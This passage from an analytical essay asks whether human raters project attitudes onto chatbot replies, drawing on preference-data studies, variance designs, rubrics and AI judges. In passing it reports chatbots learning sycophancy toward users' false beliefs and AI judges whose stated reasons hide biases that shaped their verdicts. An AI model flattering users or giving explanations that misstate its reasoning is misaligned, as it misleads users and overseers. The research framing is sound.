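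The judges' comments are more relevant to premise 3. Some liked the original because it was friendly and personable. One found it "patronizing" for an AI to pretend that it cares. Another objected to the AI implying that it was sorry, because AIs don't feel things. The second complaint is about accuracy, but "patronizing" describes an attitude, and the judge gave it as a reason for their choice. Evidently, people can find an attitude in a chatbot's warmth and mark the reply down for it. We can't tell from a few comments how often this happens, or whether the attitude came from the judge or from a phrase that many people find patronizing.

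People may want more warmth when the subject is personal. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, most of them from PRISM. The chosen replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues, because a reply can tell users their worry is understandable without sounding like a particular person. It does mean that nobody can predict how raters will judge "I can hear how worried you are about money" from a general preference for or against warmth.

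Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that preferences about tone can reverse from one dataset to another. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that picks out a small number of recurring differences between paired replies, and checked which differences predicted people's choices. Reddit users and Chatbot Arena voters favoured an informal tone with jokes and emojis, but PRISM raters disliked that tone more than any other feature.

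PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where jokes are likely to be poorly received. Reddit's data consist of votes on other people's comments. The two datasets seem to differ in what suits the occasion. In Holland's later model, such differences would belong to the canons that groups share. An explanation based on individual identity would require that different personalities happen to gather on different websites.

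How raters judge refusals also depends on the setting. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred refusals when the request was violent or illegal. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own requests, so those who vote against a refusal may feel judged, or may just want what they asked for. Neither result shows whether people prefer a warm refusal to a curt one.

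### Whether a rater's traits predict their choices

Average preferences can't test the part of Holland's theory that is most his own, which is that one person's responses follow a lasting pattern. For that, researchers need many choices from the same rater. Community Alignment identifies its raters, and Movva and colleagues used this to estimate how strongly each of them responded to each feature. They assumed that the raters' individual weights vary around an average:

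β_rater ~ N(β, τ²)

Raters differed most over whether a reply used paragraphs or bullet points. The spread in the weight they gave this feature (τ) was 0.42, and the next largest was 0.22. Most raters preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. After learning this one preference from 16 of a rater's conversations, a model predicted the rater's other choices slightly better (AUC, a standard measure, rose by 1.1%).

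Individual raters do have habits that carry over from one comparison to the next, and the clearest is a preference for or against bullet points. Taste explains this preference without any theory of personality, although Holland could have related a love of lists to a need for control. A rater who prefers paragraphs isn't misreading the response.

Another result from the same data shows the risk of inferring raters' character from their choices. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues looked at the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The penalty alone might suggest that the raters were hostile to environmentalism, but three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

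*Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to linking personality with ratings. The researchers chose 32 students, eight from each of the four types in the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a questionnaire related to the Myers-Briggs test. Each student worked on four tasks with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5, without knowing which, and rated how helpful the model was from 1 to 5.

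Overall, the two models scored almost the same (3.87 and 3.85). But "Rationals", classed as analytical on the test, gave GPT-4 an average of 4.3 and Claude 3.7, while the more imaginative "Idealists" gave GPT-4 3.6 and Claude 4.4. An average could hide opposite personal reactions in this way. In the comments, an Idealist complained about how poorly chatbots such as GPT-4 "grasp how the human mind works", and a Rational found Claude hard to rely on for anything that needed precision.

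The sample is too small to be strong evidence, since only four people of each type used each model. The effect sizes are large (d = 1.31 for Rationals and 1.44 for Idealists), but if they compare four people's averages with four others', they correspond to t-values of about 1.9 and 2.0, below the 2.4 or so needed for significance at the usual threshold. The students also wrote their own prompts, nearly five per task on average, so Rationals and Idealists may have received different answers and rated them accurately.

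Other attempts to predict ratings from raters' characteristics have found little. Cheng and colleagues checked whether race, gender, age or familiarity with chatbots predicted how much PRISM's participants liked human-like replies, and found no significant differences. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) tested whether an AI could predict learners' ratings better when given the spread of personality traits among them. This information brought its scores closer to the learners', but didn't consistently help it predict which feedback they would rate higher, which is what would matter for a reward model.

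Raters may also have few stable preferences for personality to explain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first thought one reply much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had thought it only slightly better. Guessing would have matched less than half the time, because they could also answer "about the same", but many of their slight preferences still changed within three days.

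Carelessness, haste and indifference are most plausible as explanations when a rater wouldn't make the same choice on another day. Such a choice can hardly express a theme that has governed the rater's life since infancy. Holland's theory could more plausibly explain strong preferences, although those may be strong because one reply is clearly better.

### Which findings bear on projection

The evidence on social projection is indirect but worth following up. Users who don't want to hear disagreement have a stronger preference for validation, and people tend to see a sycophantic model as unbiased. If the preference for agreement mostly disappeared when strangers rated the same replies, the original raters' own beliefs would be a likely cause, though separating projection from confidence in one's opinions would take further work.

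The complaints about patronizing chatbots are relevant to intention attribution because they show that some people find an attitude in a reply and give it as a reason for their choice, as premise 3 requires. The complaints don't show that the attitude came from the reader.

Only the findings about individual raters bear on Holland's theory. So far these are a stable difference between raters in their preference for bullet points and an unconfirmed result from 32 students. None of the findings in this section test whether raters project a fantasy or a trait that they deny in themselves. The results on jargon, refusals and the sycophancy that models learn before preference training concern bias in general, and they matter to developers regardless of Holland's theory.

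## How projection in ratings could be measured and reduced

Preference data alone can't distinguish projection from carelessness, taste or opinion, but projection in Holland's sense should produce some distinctive patterns. A rater who is projecting should react the same way to the same reply on another day, while other people react differently. The rater's account of the attitude behind the reply should fit what we already know about the rater and help predict their choice.

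### Splitting up the disagreement

A crossed design tests for the first two of these traces. Every rater scores every reply, say for how respectful it is, and a week later scores them all again. Each score then has five parts:

score = overall average + response + rater + (rater × response) + error

The response part is how much more or less respect raters in general find in this reply. The rater part is how generous this rater is with every reply. The rater × response part is what this rater finds in this reply beyond those two, and error is whatever changes from one week to the next. Suppose three raters score three refusals from 1 to 7:

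| | Curt | Neutral | Warm | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 6, 5 | 3.5 |
| Rater 2 | 4, 5 | 4, 3 | 5, 6 | 4.5 |
| Rater 3 | 5, 4 | 6, 7 | 6, 5 | 5.5 |
| Reply's average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Rater 1 is 1 point harsher than average, and the curt refusal scores 1 point below average, so we would expect Rater 1 to give it 2.5. Rater 1's two scores for it average 1.5. The 1-point difference is Rater 1's own reaction to this reply. Rater 2 reacts the other way, giving the refusal 4.5 when we would expect 3.5.

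To get variances, we first calculate a mean square for each part: square the effects, add them up, multiply by the number of scores behind each one, and divide by the number of effects that are free to vary. For replies this is 6 × (1 + 0 + 1)/2 = 6, and raters happen to give the same figure. Six of the nine rater × response effects are a full point and three are zero, so their mean square is 2 × 6/4 = 3. The two scores in each cell always differ by 1, which makes the error variance 0.5. The larger mean squares include some of the smaller sources, so we subtract those:

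- rater × response = (3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.25
- response = (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5
- rater = (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5
- error = 0.5

The total is 2.75, of which 45% is rater × response and the other three parts are 18% each.

The second round of scoring is essential. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives an example in which people rate how appropriate second-language responses are. Differences between responses account for 62% of the variance, and differences between raters account for 10%. The remaining 28% combines rater × response interaction with error. If each rater scores each response only once, we can't tell how much of that 28% would recur a week later.

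Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the full design, with each artwork or face as a "response". They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. For the artworks, the rater × response interaction accounted for 46.5% of the variance and response for 16%. For the faces, the interaction accounted for 26% and response for 45%.

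A large rater × response share isn't enough to support Holland's claim. The women said how much they liked each artwork, and differences in taste produced a larger share than in the invented example. A rater who always prefers bullet points would add to the same part of the variance. But the share must be well above zero for the claim to hold. Otherwise, raters would differ only in general severity and in slips, leaving nothing for their personalities to explain. If a theme drew a complaint one week and a compliment the next from the same rater, the design would count the change as error, and a developer couldn't distinguish it from carelessness.

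Judgments of character may be more like judgments of art than judgments of fact. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compared how well people agreed with themselves and with each other when rating faces. When they judged whether a face was male or female, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with their own and 0.79 with other people's. When they judged how dominant the person looked, the correlations were 0.62 with their own ratings and only 0.37 with other people's. Judging whether an AI's refusal is contemptuous is probably more like judging dominance.

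### What raters' perceptions reveal about them

We need information about raters from outside their ratings to separate taste from projection. The best model for this is *Perceiver Effects as Projective Tests* (Wood, Harms and Vazire, 2010), which studied perceiver effects, or people's general tendencies to see others in a certain way. In one of its three studies, 365 first-year students described themselves and up to three randomly chosen people from their dormitory floor, using adjectives such as "kind-hearted" and "hostile". In another, members of fraternities and sororities described one another.

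When a student described two people, how positively they described one correlated with how positively they described the other, at 0.38 in the dormitories and 0.35 in the fraternities and sororities. So more than a third of the variance in a single description came from the student giving it. The tendency also lasted. From 158 members who rated different people a year apart, Wood and colleagues estimated that members' average ratings in the two years would correlate at 0.69 if they rated many people each time.

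These tendencies were linked to character. Students who called themselves angry or hostile described a given floormate less positively (r = −0.25), which implies a correlation of about −0.40 with how they saw people in general. Fraternity and sorority members whom their peers considered conscientious also described others more positively (r = 0.22), so the link can't come entirely from how people fill in questionnaires. Kenny notes in *Interpersonal Perception* that women, securely attached people and people who aren't narcissistic see others more positively, but that none of these effects is very large.

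People did more than assume that others resembled them. Extraverts did not see others as significantly more extraverted in any of the three studies. Agreeable people saw others as more agreeable, but also as more conscientious, emotionally stable and open.

These findings partly support Holland, who would have expected people to have a lasting way of seeing others that is connected with the rest of their personality. But a single dimension, how favourably someone sees people, accounted for most of the differences between perceivers. That is far simpler than an identity theme like the one he found in Robert Frost.

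A perceiver effect is also a rater effect, so it largely cancels out when a rater compares two replies, as general harshness does. A rater's personality can change their choice only if it affects their view of one reply more than their view of the other.

The students had also met the people they described, so a hostile student may have received colder treatment from the rest of the floor and reported it accurately. Raters who all read the same replies to a stranger's prompt don't have this problem.

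### A blind test for raters

A study of projection in ratings could run as follows.

1. Some weeks beforehand, researchers give 60 raters personality questionnaires, ask for their opinions on the topics that will come up, and interview them about everyday life. Someone writes a short profile of each rater from this material alone.
2. The raters read 40 pairs of replies to strangers' prompts. For each reply they complete the sentence "This reply was trying to …", and for each pair they choose the better reply. They repeat all of this a week later.
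3. A judge who knows none of the raters receives one rater's sentences and two profiles, and picks the profile that fits. The judge repeats this for all 60.
4. The judge also predicts, from each profile, what that rater will choose in pairs for which the judge hasn't seen the sentences.

The judge has to work blind because interpreters can find what they expect. *Stimulus Features of the Object Relations Technique Affecting the Linguistic Qualities* reports that tests based on ambiguous pictures lost favour after researchers criticised them for being coded subjectively and predicting real behaviour poorly. A judge who guessed would match half the raters correctly on average, and would get 37 or more of the 60 right a little less than 5% of the time. The wrong profile should belong to someone of similar age, education and first language, and an editor should paraphrase the sentences so that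 vocabulary doesn't identify the rater.

Half the raters should write their sentences before choosing and half afterwards. If the sentences predict choices only when raters write them afterwards, they are probably justifications for choices already made. Raters should also be free to list several intentions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the set of answers a rater would consistently accept from the answer they give when the form allows only one. Some apparent disagreement between raters could therefore come from the form.

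The predictions in step 4 have to be more accurate than simpler ones based on how popular each reply is, how much the rater likes length and lists, and what the rater thinks about the topic. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a similar check by Carlson, Vazire and Furr, who tested whether people know what impression they make or merely assume that others see them as they see themselves. After controlling for self-image, they found that people still had some real knowledge of the impression they make. If a rater's opinion of borrowing predicts their choices about the loan, and the rest of the profile doesn't improve the prediction, social projection or plain disagreement is a better explanation than an identity theme.

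These measures would not detect projection that all raters share. If every rater wrongly found contempt in the curt refusal, its average rating would be low and the raters would agree, just as if the contempt were really there. To detect shared projection, researchers have to keep the text the same and change what readers believe about it.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested the effect of authorship labels with 556 people and 30 pairs of short passages. Each pair retold the same anecdote about a bus passenger in a given style, with one version by the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4. Participants chose the version that better matched the style. They chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. On average, then, readers favoured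 whichever text was labelled as human.

For the refusals, researchers could tell half the raters that a company's lawyers had drafted the ten words and the other half that a debt counsellor had. Any difference between the groups' average scores would measure the shared effect of believing one or the other. If raters within a group also differed from each other in stable ways that matched the profiles, that would be evidence of idiosyncratic projection.

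### Changing who rates and what they are asked

Having different people write the prompts and judge the replies would be a cheap remedy. If the untested conjecture about author-coupled labelling is right, this would stop raters from rewarding replies that echo their own opinions. It wouldn't affect reactions that strangers share, and the developer would lose the judgment of the person who knows best what they were asking for.

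Rubrics replace an open question with narrow ones. A rater asked "Which refusal is better?" can mark a reply down for imagined contempt, but "Does the reply say that the user could lose the house?" leaves almost no room for that. Recent results are mixed on whether rubrics make raters agree more. In *DETECT* (2025), reviewers of simplified German texts agreed at 0.75 with a refined rubric, compared with 0.32 in earlier work with the original criteria, though the datasets differ too much for a direct comparison. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that raters using one rubric for students' answers disagreed on most of the economics criteria but agreed more about overall performance.

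Raters' accuracy depends heavily on who writes the rubric. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators picked the right reply 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with model-written ones.

Even a criterion that sounds objective, such as length, may be subjective. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two sets of labels for 50 items, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.87 on whether a response was natural but 0.51 on its length, because "just right" and "too brief" have no clear boundary. One set dated from when the items were written, so this isn't an ordinary comparison of two raters. Still, a rater who resents a curt refusal could easily express that resentment by marking the response "too brief".

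*JudgmentBench* is the most direct test of rubrics against preferences. It had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work of three intended quality levels. In direct comparisons, they favoured the piece meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That piece scored higher on a rubric only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and scoring took more than twice as long. About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. The rubrics may therefore have left out qualities that experienced lawyers notice but can't easily list. However, the work meant to be better was usually longer, and by one estimate about 66% of the direct comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length, so some of what the rubrics missed may have been a bias towards longer documents.

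Raters can also let their general impression of a reply affect their score on each criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone who feels despised by the curt refusal may mark it down for clarity as well. Even if a rubric raises agreement, the raters may all be misreading the reply in the same way.

Recruiting more varied raters changes the average of their projections, ideally until it matches the average among users, without changing how each person projects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a study by Santy and colleagues showing that language datasets align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. But demographically varied raters may not have varied projections, since the demographic traits recorded in PRISM explained little of how its participants differed.

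### Correcting the data and the reward

A developer can also record who made each choice. Take the earlier case in which opposite projections shrank the curt refusal's learned lead from 1 to 0.80. A reward model given each rater's identity learns gaps of 2 and 0, which average to the correct 1. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Davani and colleagues found that models that preserve individual annotators' perspectives can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

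This should work well against idiosyncratic projection if each rater supplies enough choices. It can't distinguish projection from taste, though, and averaging the individual gaps doesn't remove any shift the raters share. If the developer instead gives each user a chatbot tuned to similar raters, people who tend to hear contempt will get gentler and gentler refusals. Some may like that, but a user who needs a firm warning about the loan could be worse off.

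Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a user's false belief. They chose the penalty so that the trained chatbot is no more sycophantic than the starting model, but is as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. If there are only two possible replies, and the one that agrees with the user scores 0.24 higher than the one that corrects them, the penalty is 0.24, and training leaves the odds between the two replies unchanged.

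The penalty works whether raters favoured agreement because of projection, politeness or haste, but someone has to identify the behaviour that needs correcting. This is feasible when a response agrees with a factual mistake, and much harder when a refusal is curt without being contemptuous. A developer who raised the curt refusal's score because they thought raters had imagined the contempt would be replacing the raters' reading with their own.

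Automatic checks on raters mostly catch problems other than projection. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring self-consistency by showing a rater the same comparison again to see whether they repeat their choice. This exposes raters who choose at random, but someone who finds contempt in every brief refusal would pass easily. A vendor that kept only its most consistent raters might end up with more of these people. Checking whether raters agree with one another can remove unusual readings but not shared ones.

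### Whether AI judges are less biased

An AI judge may share human raters' biases even though it has no childhood or psychological defences, because it learned to judge from human writing and often from human preferences. Haverals and Martin gave 13 AI models the same passages as their human participants. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The 34.3-point difference between the two labelled conditions was 2.5 times the human one, and it persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice during training, including from preference data, though they didn't test where it came from.

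Other experiments found smaller or less uniform effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), naming a person or an AI as the source changed several models' agreement with a statement by less than 1%. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues biased people more than models in judging fallacies. According to *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), an Anthropic judge model favoured texts labelled as a rival company's work, while a Google judge model marked such texts down.

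The type of task may partly explain this variation. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found stronger biases when AI judges assessed creative writing, where the criteria are open-ended. The judges' explanations almost never mentioned the author's stated age, even when it had influenced the verdict, so asking an AI judge for its reasons is a poor way to check for bias.

AI judges also have preferences that people don't share as strongly. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of replies with equivalent content, one in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and the other in plain prose. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often.

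AI judges also do not resolve questions on which people are divided. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. In the seven studies with better human agreement, agreement between people averaged 0.61, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all but the oldest model. In the other seven, agreement between people was 0.28, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Using a single AI judge would remove the rater × response variance from a preference dataset, but only because every rating would reflect the same reader's reactions.

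AI judges might be less prone to halo effects. According to *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), models keep the different dimensions of trust fairly separate, while people tend to merge them into an overall impression of a "good person". That overall impression resembles the single dimension Wood and colleagues found. An AI judge might therefore mark a refusal down for its tone without marking it down for accuracy, but the study concerned trust in people and didn't test this.

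### When the reader's reaction is what matters

All these remedies treat the rater's reaction as a source of error, but sometimes the developer needs to measure that reaction. If a ten-word refusal makes most users feel despised, that is a real effect of the refusal, even if there was no attitude behind the words. A rubric that checked only for a warning and an alternative would not measure this effect.

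How much weight the reaction deserves depends on the task:

| Task | Does the felt intention matter? | What to ask raters |
|---|---|---|
| Condolences, or an apology to a customer | Yes, it is most of the point | How would the recipient feel? |
| Emotional support | Yes, but feeling better isn't the only aim | Does it comfort the user? Separately, does it help? |
| Refusing a risky loan request | It matters for the wording, not for the decision | Should the model refuse? Separately, how does the refusal come across? |
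| Checking a contract, a dose or a calculation | No | Is it correct? |

Agreement between raters is a rough guide to how much a task's ratings depend on personal response. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. Low agreement doesn't always reflect personal response, because experts can also disagree about facts.

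When people rate emotional support, it helps to ask separately how far a reply soothed the user and how far it reframed the problem. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies on both qualities and agreed well (0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing), so trained people can assess them separately. Users are the best authority on whether a reply comforted them, but they may not be able to tell whether it helped them see the problem more clearly.

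Even when ratings are meant to measure feelings, the developer wants to know how users feel, and the rater is only a stand-in for them. Leder and colleagues tested one way to narrow the gap by asking half of their participants to judge as other people would. Individual taste, measured as rater × response variance divided by the sum of that and response variance, fell from 74% to 68% for artworks and from 36% to 27% for faces. The instruction helps a little, but people who guess at others' reactions tend to start from their own. For the curt refusal, a more reliable method would be to show it to a sample of users who have had requests turned down and ask how it made them feel.
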